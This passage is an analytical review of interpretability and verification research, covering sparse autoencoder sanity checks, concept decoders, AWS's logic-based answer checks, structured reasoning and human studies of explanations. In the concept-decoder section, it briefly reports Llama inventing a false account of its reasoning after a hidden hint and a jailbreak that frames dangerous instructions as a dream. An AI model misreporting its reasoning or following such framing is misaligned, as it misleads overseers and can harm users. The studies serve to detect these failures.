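The features may not be units of the model at all, because an autoencoder can reproduce a model's states quite well without finding what they are made of. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

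Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One restricted version kept its feature vectors (the decoder) fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" version could change each vector as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A third kept the encoder fixed at random values, which largely determined the contexts in which each feature became active.

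They then applied standard measures. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a property such as the sentiment of a text, and guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, they try, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the other facts unchanged.

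| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model also wrote a description of each feature, and a second copy of the model used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. Fully trained features scored 0.90, and soft-frozen features, whose directions had barely moved from random values, scored 0.88. Descriptions such as "words expressing kindness" fitted these soft-frozen features. A fluent description that predicts where a feature is active therefore does not show that training discovered the feature.

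Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen one on editing. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for the target and 1 for the rest, an average of 0.5, so the frozen decoder's editing score of 0.554 is not far above that of an edit with no effect. At a later layer of the same model, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the test could not distinguish them.

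The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But when the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.681. Their main conclusion, that dictionaries can score high on these measures despite having learned little about individual features, therefore still holds. They call this a criticism of the measures and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

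They did not test transcoders, so the numbers do not apply directly to the Dallas graph. The swap to Sacramento is also a more specific result than an average editing score. It would still be worth running a similar control, in which researchers train a transcoder with nearly random feature vectors, redraw the graph and repeat the swap. If Haiku still answered "Sacramento", the experiment would show that its hidden states contain the name of the U.S. state in an editable form, but not that the model itself uses the "Texas" features.

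### Another seed, another set of features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's features change when only the random seed changes. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared under different seeds. They found this dependence on the seed across three language models and several types of autoencoder, though an older type was more stable than the newer TopK design.

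The two-number example shows how this can happen. One dictionary contains the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and another contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first describes the state (3, 4) with one feature of strength 5, while the second needs two features, of strengths 3 and 4. For the state (5, 0), the first dictionary needs two features and the second needs one. Both dictionaries reconstruct both states perfectly, and if the states are equally common, both incur the same penalty for the features they use. Training therefore favors neither dictionary, and the random seed determines which one it produces. Researchers who label the features will then give two different accounts of the same model.

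Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by estimating how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the hidden states and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. In an artificial model, autoencoders trained from different seeds learned groups of features that covered the same space but divided it differently, as the two dictionaries above do.

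This makes the 30 per cent figure less alarming, because the features that disappear may not matter much. A simple precaution would be to train several dictionaries and base an explanation only on features that recur, although a recurring feature can still have a misleading label. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

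### Several explanations that all fit

Even a perfect dictionary might not be enough to determine how a model reaches its answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one such explanation can pass the usual tests, which is again the question of identifiability. Correct decisions did not determine the driving model's concepts, but here the researchers could also look inside the network and change its parts.

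They trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR through different intermediate steps. It can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

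The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. One was to search the network for circuits (subsets of neurons and connections) that gave the right answer on their own. Many circuits did so without error, and there were often several consistent ways to interpret what the neurons in a single circuit computed. The other was to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding neurons always had the same effect on the output. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in several places.

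The second result bears most directly on the Dallas experiment, because it rests on interventions. A successful intervention supports an explanation but does not rule out rivals that predict the same effect. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so two explanations have few chances to disagree. A language model accepts far more inputs, any of which might reveal that an explanation is wrong. But it also has many more parts in which a search can find a matching explanation, and nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a model the size of Haiku.

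Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. The pragmatic one is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Another is to adopt stricter criteria, or to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. The pragmatic reply is reasonable for an engineer fixing a fault, but it works less well for accountability. Suppose two explanations of a refused loan fit the lender's model equally well. In one, the model uses the applicant's address to estimate income, and in the other it uses the address to infer ethnicity. The lender could publish the first, which would pass every test, and the applicant would have no way to show that the second was the better description.

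### Training a second model to explain the first

Attribution graphs need experts to read them. Researchers at Transluce tried to automate that work in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). An encoder reads the hidden states in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and passes on only the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts at each position. A decoder, an adapted copy of the same language model, receives only those concepts and a question in plain English, such as whether the assistant is using any shortcuts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts useful for many questions.

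The researchers train the two together on ordinary web text. The language model reads a passage, and the decoder uses only the concepts to predict the words that follow. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user. Another program writes a description of each concept from the texts that activate it most.

In one test, researchers asked Llama for prime numbers it had not memorised, such as the 9,973rd, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, Llama tended to invent a calculation. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint. In another test, the researchers tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder recognised the trick in half of the cases, while every other method did so in fewer than 30 per cent.

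The concept list sometimes lacks information the decoder needs. For one of the other tricks, replacing the list with the full hidden states more than tripled the decoder's success. The best results on the secret hints also came without the list. But without it, nobody can trace the decoder's answers to particular concepts, as the list was meant to allow.

Some of the concept descriptions are hard to connect to the answers they are supposed to support. When Llama assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The researchers also injected known concepts into Llama to check the descriptions against them. Both their encoder and an ordinary sparse autoencoder reliably found related concepts, but the autoencoder found more concepts that were directly relevant.

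The evidence about cause is weaker than in the Dallas experiment. Llama refused 50 harmful requests and usually cited the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, a highly active concept had a description that included "legal or formal contexts". Huang and colleagues treat this as corroboration and acknowledge that directly testing why a model refuses is difficult. The same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in much text unrelated to liability. The decoder is also a language model, and because the question mentions concern for itself as an option, it could guess a self-interested motive from its own training.

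The explanation of an arithmetic mistake has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When researchers asked the decoder what else the model was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Treating the numbers as dates would explain the mistake, because 9/11 comes after 9/9. Earlier researchers had suppressed neurons related to dates in Llama and found that the error went away. That experiment, not the agreement between the decoder and its concepts, shows that dates cause the mistake. Researchers could test the refusals in the same way, by suppressing the legal concept and checking whether Llama still refused.

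## Checking answers against a policy written in logic

Researchers use attribution graphs to try to recover how a language model reached its answer. A company whose chatbot answers questions about refunds or staff leave may care more about whether the answers agree with its rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that tests this. The tool stores a policy as logical formulas, translates each answer into the same notation, and uses a solver to determine whether the answer follows from the policy. AWS's announcement of the preview, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate.

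### From a handbook to formulas

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the system works. It splits a document, such as a staff handbook, into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can formalise and writes them as variables and rules. If the notation contains an error, the program returns it to the model for repair. It then merges variables from different passages that appear to mean the same thing. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule as an example:

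(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

The arrow means "if … then", and each operator comes before the things it applies to. In English, the rule is "if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible for parental leave". Each variable has a written description, which language models later use to translate questions and answers. If the description of tenureMonths lacks an instruction to convert years to months, the models may translate "2 years" as 2.

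The company's staff can then correct the rules. To help them, the program uses fixed templates to display each rule in English, as MYCIN did. It also flags contradictory rules and unused variables, and generates test cases from the rules. An and colleagues recommend carefully reading every rule as a strong guarantee of correctness, but a 274-page document in their tests produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

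### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that she is full-time and has worked for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Three language models separately translate this exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). A solver checks whether the three translations mean the same thing, and by default the program continues only if all three agree.

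The solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true, or proves that no such values exist. In the table, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, and ⊨ means "entails".

| Verdict | Condition | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P (the premises contradict the rules) | Look for contradictions in the question and the policy |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C (the claim must be false) | Do not show the answer |
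| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C (the claim must be true) | Show the answer and keep a record of the rules |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | Add missing conditions, ask the user, or show the answer with a caveat |

The solver tests for "Impossible" first because anything follows from a contradiction. If it didn't, a claim and its opposite would both count as proved. The program only reports its verdict, and AWS leaves it to the company's own software to determine what to show.

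An and colleagues use a park's admission policy to show why a solver can help. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can enter in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. Two Claude models asked to judge this answer accepted it, because the ordinary senior price is $35.75. The solver found that she can buy 15 credits for $9 and use them to pay $15 of the fee. This reduces her discount, but her total still falls to $35.34, so she can enter.

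Even this result depends on how the program translates the policy, which adds a 10 per cent tax to "the final expense". The program taxes the $32.13 the visitor spends, for a total of $35.34. If it taxed the full admission fee of $38.13 instead, she would need $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot's "no" would be correct.

### A part-time worker asks for leave

Suppose a policy reads "full-time staff with 12 months' service get parental leave", and a chatbot grants leave to a part-time worker with 14 months' service. The premises are isFullTime = false and tenureMonths = 14, and the claim is that she is eligible. The program could write the policy as "if":

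(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

The worker is not full-time, so the condition is false and the rule places no restriction on her eligibility. The solver can make the formulas true with or without leave for her, and the verdict is "Satisfiable". The program could also write the policy as "if and only if":

(= eligibleForParentalLeave (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)))

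Eligibility must now have the same truth value as the condition, which is false, so eligibility is false too. No values make both the rule and the claim true, so the verdict is "Invalid". The solver is right both times, but how one sentence is translated determines whether the company's software must withhold the answer or may show it with a caveat.

Having three models translate the exchange does not protect against this problem, because the doubt is about the stored rule, which the models do not retranslate. All three would probably agree that the worker is part-time with 14 months' service.

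AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends "if … then" for every conditional rule. Yet An and colleagues, in their instructions to language models that judge answers, give the example of a policy that grants leave to employees with at least a year's service, and classify an answer that grants it after three months as invalid. Most people would read the policy that way, but an "if" rule alone does not deny leave to those with less service. In a smaller mismatch, the AWS guide describes a rule as covering employees with "12+ months" but writes the condition as more than 12, which excludes someone with exactly 12.

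Using "if and only if" everywhere would cause other errors. If a later page of the handbook gave part-time staff leave after two years, the two rules would contradict each other for anyone who qualified under the later one. An and colleagues met a similar problem in Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence denies refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated, and a later section makes exceptions, including for passengers denied boarding. The program wrote these as separate rules and left the exception out of the first, so it classified a correct answer about denied boarding as "Impossible". In logic, a later exception does not automatically override a general rule, so somebody has to write the exception into the rule.

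### What "99 per cent" measures

An and colleagues tested the system on questions about 59 documents from ConditionalQA, a collection in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They created wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or changing yes to no, and also included questions the documents could not answer. They ran each of the 377 valid and 186 other examples three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The system used the automatically written rules without human correction.

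Their main measure is soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The system wrongly approved 10 answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge that this measure rewards abstention, since a program that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. They also report recall, the share of valid answers that the system approved, which was 169 out of 1,131, or 14.9 per cent. Precision, the share of approvals that were correct, was 169 out of 179, or 94.4 per cent. About one approval in 18 was therefore wrong, which matters more than soundness to someone reading an approved answer.

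| Method | Soundness (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations must agree | 99.4 | 94.4 | 14.9 | 42.4 |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 98.4 | 92.2 | 28.0 | 50.2 |
| Language models as judges, all three must approve | 98.2 | 92.4 | 32.4 | 52.9 |
| LINC, another system that uses logic | 99.9 | 98.7 | 6.6 | 37.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 83.8 |

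For the general release, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That claim may rest on other tests. In this one, the system detected 14.9 per cent of correct responses and was 42.4 per cent accurate overall, while approving every answer would have been 67 per cent accurate. An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person, whereas a wrong approval may mislead a customer. This is reasonable for a bank or an insurer if it has enough staff to handle the extra cases.

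The table gives little evidence that logic itself makes approvals more accurate. With one translation, the system performed about as well as the three judges, which used no solver. Its soundness rose above 99 per cent only when it made three translations and required at least two to agree, which cut its recall from 28.0 to 16.9 per cent. No panel of judges in the comparison was as cautious, and a more cautious panel might have improved in the same way.

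Having people correct the rules may help more. After several hours' work on the Ryanair policy, soundness rose from 96.8 to 100 per cent and recall from 25.0 to 45.5 per cent. But the test had only 62 examples, and the researchers had used some of them while making the corrections. The system should have rejected just 18 of the answers. A system that wrongly approved 15 per cent of such answers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistake on 18.

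The program's feedback can also help a language model revise rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent, but the same system gave the feedback and judged the result. On ConditionalQA, ten rounds raised approvals from 55 to 123, and a panel of three language models rejected roughly four in ten of the 123. The panel also rejects many correct answers, so its rejection rate is not an error rate, but it is a reason to have people check the revised answers.

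All these figures are the company's own. Nearly all the paper's authors work for AWS, and the altered version of ConditionalQA is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the main test exactly. They can test the service on their own policies, preferably with real chatbot mistakes, since An and colleagues concede that their artificial errors may not represent those well.

### What an approved answer establishes

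A verdict of "Valid" means the claim follows from the written rules and the translated premises. The program returns the rules it relied on, and anyone with a theorem prover can verify the inference. AWS advises companies to log these rules, which include the policy version. If a customer later disputes an answer, the company can find and correct the rule responsible.

The rules explain the verdict but not how the chatbot reached its answer. MYCIN's trace listed the rules that had produced its advice, whereas a chatbot may have guessed its answer or copied it from another company's policy in its training data. The list of rules is therefore a post-hoc explanation of the chatbot's answer and fails the test of nativeness.

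The verdict also covers only what the program translated. In an AWS example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the program may approve the claim, although it will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate. The solver also doesn't test whether the premises are true or the rules are good. If a company's policy unlawfully excluded part-time staff from leave, the program would confirm every decision to refuse them leave on that basis.

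*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) takes the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, translates each step into first-order logic, and checks the resulting argument. This can expose a step that does not follow, which a check of the final answer would miss. But the written argument may still differ from the computation that produced the answer.

### Reasoning in labelled sections

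Developers can also train a model to write its reasoning in a fixed structure without translating it into logic or running a solver. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems in six labelled sections. Each model restates the problem, lists the facts, makes a plan, works through the solution, gives the answer, and assesses its own work with a confidence score from 0 to 10.

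The models first learned the format from about 8,000 worked examples. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems then rewarded four things equally: a correct answer, the right sections in the right order, references to earlier sections, and a confidence score that matched the result. A program awarded the points for references by checking only whether the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appeared in the working. Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary versions of the models with the same amount of data, without the sections and with a reward only for correct answers.

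They tested faithfulness by adding a hint to each problem, "An authoritative professor indicates the answer is", followed by the correct answer. They then looked at cases in which the model had been wrong without the hint and was right with it:

φ = cases in which the model mentions the hint / all such cases

The structured models scored higher than the ordinary ones in all 12 comparisons (three model sizes on four sets of problems). For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, φ rose from 0.660 to 0.957 on competition mathematics and from 0.894 to 0.966 on school mathematics. The gain was smaller on graduate-level science questions, from 0.817 to 0.856.

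The result shows that the models leave out an obvious clue less often, but not that they report what caused their answers. A model trained to list every given fact will tend to list the professor's hint whether or not it uses the hint. The measure can also wrongly count a model as unfaithful when it solves a problem on its second attempt without using the hint and does not mention it. Most importantly, an influence that is not written in the problem, such as a memorised solution, has no obvious place in the list of facts.

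In another test, a language model judged whether the working followed the restated problem, the listed facts and the plan. The structured models complied in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. The test measures whether parts of a text agree, not whether the text produced the answer. References between sections seem to have little effect on compliance. Reinforcement learning raised the share of solutions containing each kind of reference from 7–66 per cent to 82–100 per cent, but compliance hardly changed.

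Sun and colleagues report stronger evidence from an intervention. When they corrupted the restated problem, the facts and the plan, accuracy fell sharply, so the model does use those sections to work out the answer. It could still use information that it doesn't write down. The structured models were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, and a teacher checking a solution may well find the structured format easier to read. But no program verifies the steps, and a false step can appear under the right heading.

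### Which steps an execution ontology runs

Anantharangachar (2026), in *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning*, proposes to turn reasoning into steps that a program can run. The framework first assigns a problem to a "theorem family", which is a subject area such as group theory or clinical diagnosis. It then selects an ontology for that area and identifies the objects in the problem. A state consists of an object and its properties. An operator is an action with preconditions and effects, and running it changes the state as follows:

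new state = (old state − removed properties) ∪ added properties

For the leave policy, an operator called "grant leave" might require the properties "full-time" and "12 months' service" and add the property "leave granted". The part-time worker's state lacks "full-time", so the program cannot run the operator for her. The program also checks conditions that every state must satisfy, and it checks each operator's contract, which specifies what must hold before and after the operator runs. A planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads to the goal, and the resulting graph records each state and operator.

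The program therefore executes the state changes and the checks on them, but the subject area, the ontology and the starting facts come from interpreting the text of the problem rather than from running operators. If the framework misread "part-time" as "full-time", every later step could run correctly and grant the leave. Anantharangachar emphasises that anyone can replay the graph, but a replay counts as successful if it reaches the same goal state, so it would reproduce this mistake. The framework is also not designed to produce formal proofs, so despite its name, a completed graph does not mean that the program has proved a theorem.

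Anantharangachar reports that the framework was highly reliable at assigning subject areas and building ontologies. The main bottlenecks were creating the required states and satisfying the conditions on them, so the framework can produce a readable structure for a problem and still fail to execute a solution. For each problem, it keeps an audit record of which stages succeeded, including whether execution reached the goal, which a reader needs to tell a completed derivation from a plan that stopped partway.

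## Whether an ontology makes explanations better for the people who use them

Confalonieri and Guizzardi expect ontologies to make explanations easier to understand, partly because a program can move up or down a hierarchy of concepts to suit its audience. They also say that evaluating whether people understand such explanations, and whether the explanations work, remains a challenge. An ontology can also organise evidence about how another model behaves, so that people can query that evidence. In *OCCAM*, Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds an ontology from experiments on an image classifier, and they compare the resulting explanations with simpler ones.

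### Erasing a parrot from a photograph

OCCAM needs only a classifier's scores, so it can test a commercial service whose owner keeps the internals secret. For each photograph, a model that accepts images and text lists the concepts it sees, such as "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw". A second model marks the pixels that belong to each concept, and the program discards any concept it cannot locate. A third model erases those pixels and fills the gap with plausible background. The program then sends the altered photograph to the classifier and calculates

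s = f(x) − f(x̃)

where x is the original photograph, x̃ is the altered one, and f is the score for the class that the classifier originally chose. If erasing the feathers lowered the score for "macaw" from 0.9 to 0.2, s would be 0.7.

OCCAM stores each result in a knowledge graph, linked to the photograph and the concept it came from. A program checks the graph against the ontology, but it cannot detect when the second model has marked a beak in the wrong place. To explain a class, a language model queries the graph for the average effect of erasing each concept, then writes a report.

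In one report on a class of parrots, erasing "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" or "plumage" greatly lowered the classifier's confidence, while erasing the beak or the eye had very little effect. The report concludes that the classifier relies mainly on those five concepts and not on the shape of the beak and eye, which people might consider distinctive.

This explanation is weaker than it looks. Four of the five influential concepts are names for the whole bird, so erasing any of them probably removes much the same pixels. If so, the finding shows little more than that the classifier needs to see a parrot to recognise one. A beak is also much smaller than a whole bird, and the query behind this report averages the drops without adjusting for size, although Russo and colleagues do adjust for it when they compare several classifiers. The classifier may also use the beak but still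 recognise the bird by its feathers when the beak is missing. To find out, researchers would have to erase the beak and feathers separately and together.

### Text, JSON and ontology

Russo and colleagues gave a language model the same measurements in three forms: a plain-text summary, a flat JSON file (a list of labelled values) and the ontology, which the model could query. With each form, the model wrote reports on five randomly chosen classes. Four other language models and 30 people then rated the reports from 1 to 5 for how well they were grounded in a set of images. The people were non-experts recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

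| Form of the evidence | 30 people | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | Gemma 27B | Qwen 235B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.00 | 4.31 |
| JSON | 4.33 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.40 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Ontology | 4.70 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.60 | 5.00 | 4.78 |

The ontology scored highest with every judge, and JSON did no better than plain text. Averaged across the five judges, the ontology beat plain text by 0.47 points and JSON by 0.55, but that average counts the 30 people as one judge. The people alone rated the ontology only 0.15 points above plain text and 0.37 above JSON.

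The language models' scores are all multiples of 0.2, as would be expected if each model gave each of the five reports one whole-number rating. If so, ChatGPT and Gemma each rated the ontology above plain text by only one point on one report. The differences were larger for Gemini and Qwen, at four and five points across the five reports. All three formats averaged above 4, so the scale left little room for improvement.

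Even if the advantage is real, it might come from the ability to run queries rather than from the ontology's formal logic. The language model could query for what it needed only in the ontology condition, but an ordinary database would allow that too. Russo and colleagues could separate the two effects by adding a fourth condition in which the model queries the JSON data.

The ratings also don't measure whether the reports are useful. Judges compared each report with images, not with the classifier's behaviour. A report saying that the classifier recognises macaws by their hooked beaks would fit the photographs very well, even though OCCAM's measurements don't support it. Russo and colleagues describe the human ratings as a check on the language models, not a formal user study. Nobody used the reports to make decisions, so the scores are not evidence that people make better decisions with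 an ontology.

Many studies of structured explanations measure people's preferences or ratings without testing whether the explanations improve their decisions. In *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders (extended version)* (2024), 30 students preferred short summaries to full graph paths about 79 per cent of the time and rated the summaries highly for comprehensibility. This result can help a designer choose between the two displays, but it does not show that either helped anyone choose a better product. The people who judged Steerling's concept names also rated them without using them to make decisions.

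*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust such ratings. In the study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model, then rated the quality of its explanations on a scale with a maximum of 1. One group received accurate advice but no explanations, and still rated the explanations 0.74. Scores across all the groups ranged only from 0.71 to 0.78.

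### How many concepts people can handle

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability in 125 people from Mechanical Turk, using a classifier that recognises scenes such as bedrooms. Each person saw ten photographs and had to work out which of four classes the model had chosen for each one.

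Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and a program added up those concepts' weights to give each class a score. In the table, their prediction is the class with the highest score. A fourth group instead saw example images the model had assigned to each class.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
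|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers chose only photographs for which the correct concepts would give the model's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100 per cent. The mistakes came from people misjudging what was in the picture. People using concepts scored at most 4.8 points higher than people using example images. Individual scores varied so much that the standard error of this difference would be about 7 points if the groups were equal in size. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that concepts helped people predict the model better than examples did, and the concepts took longer to use.

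Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, partly because 82 per cent of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 per cent chose 64. Participants' predictions were about as accurate with 8 concepts as with 32, and no group was tested with more. The limit is therefore better evidence of how many concepts people will accept than of the number at which their performance would collapse. The bird classifier's 112 concepts are still far more than this experiment suggests people would check.

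### Finding the faulty step

Structure may be more useful for checking an argument than for predicting a classifier's output. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students at two American universities to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, and nine contained a planted error. In the graph format, nodes represented quantities and edges represented the operations connecting them.

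| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures, but they did not differ significantly from one another. They also shared features that plain text lacked, including coloured quantities and a summary beside the problem. In judging solutions, interactive text, which had these features but no graph, beat plain text by 7.1 points, compared with 12.1 for the graph. The study therefore suggests that a well-designed interface helps, but does not establish whether the graph itself adds anything.

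A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group achieved. A higher score in the first column may therefore mean that students were more suspicious, not that they understood more. Each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to measure how often students call correct solutions wrong. The faulty step is much harder to guess, so the second column is better evidence. The statistics need some caution, because the paper gives the same test statistic (13.12) for accuracy, error location and time, and at least two of the three are probably misprints.

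A graph can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) observed 14 practitioners using LinkQ, which uses a language model to turn questions into knowledge graph queries. LinkQ shows each query as a diagram, with a written explanation and a table of its entities and relations. The researchers deliberately included questions that the language model answered wrongly.

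Even experts in knowledge graphs tended to trust these answers too much when the diagram matched the way they would have searched the graph themselves or when the summary sounded plausible. Some thought up circumstances that could make an obviously wrong answer right. People with less experience of knowledge graphs found little value in the diagrams and preferred the chat window. These observations suggest that even a trained reader may miss the constraint applied to the wrong people in CCoR's query about American directors, although it is visible in the query. Li and colleagues had no comparison group without diagrams, so they cannot show how much of the misplaced trust the diagrams caused.

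### Following a model when it is wrong

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists both separately from agreement, which is how often people follow the model's advice. Agreement rises when people follow more advice, whether that advice is right or wrong.

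In Furby and colleagues' blackjack study, people who saw concepts agreed with the model more often, and chose the best move more often, than those who saw only its advice. Accuracy rose from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with an accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a less accurate one. The combined improvement was just significant on a one-tailed test for a gain (p = 0.042). Editing the concepts brought no significant improvement. With only 13 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

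A second study by the same researchers involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed skin conditions from ten images, with help from a model that was correct on 70 per cent of them. They agreed with the model's original answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they edited no concepts, and 65.6 per cent of the time when they edited some. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors who made no edits over-trusted the model, and that editing brought their trust closer to its accuracy. But doctors may have edited concepts mostly when the model's answer already looked doubtful, in which case their high agreement on the remaining images could have been justified.

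The edits often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnoses. This result is less encouraging than those for birds and X-rays, where the simulated corrections always used the true values.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger experiments with better comparisons. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone, see the model's answer, see its answer with six concepts, or see the same concepts and be able to edit them. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The table gives the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

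| Items | No AI | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| All sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| Sparrows the model got right | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |

The effect of the concepts has to be judged against the group that saw only the model's answer. With emails, people shown concepts scored 7 points higher than people working alone, but the answer by itself accounted for 5 of those points. The full groups with concepts did not score significantly higher overall than the answer-only group in either experiment. Anyone who copied the model's answers would have scored 80 per cent.

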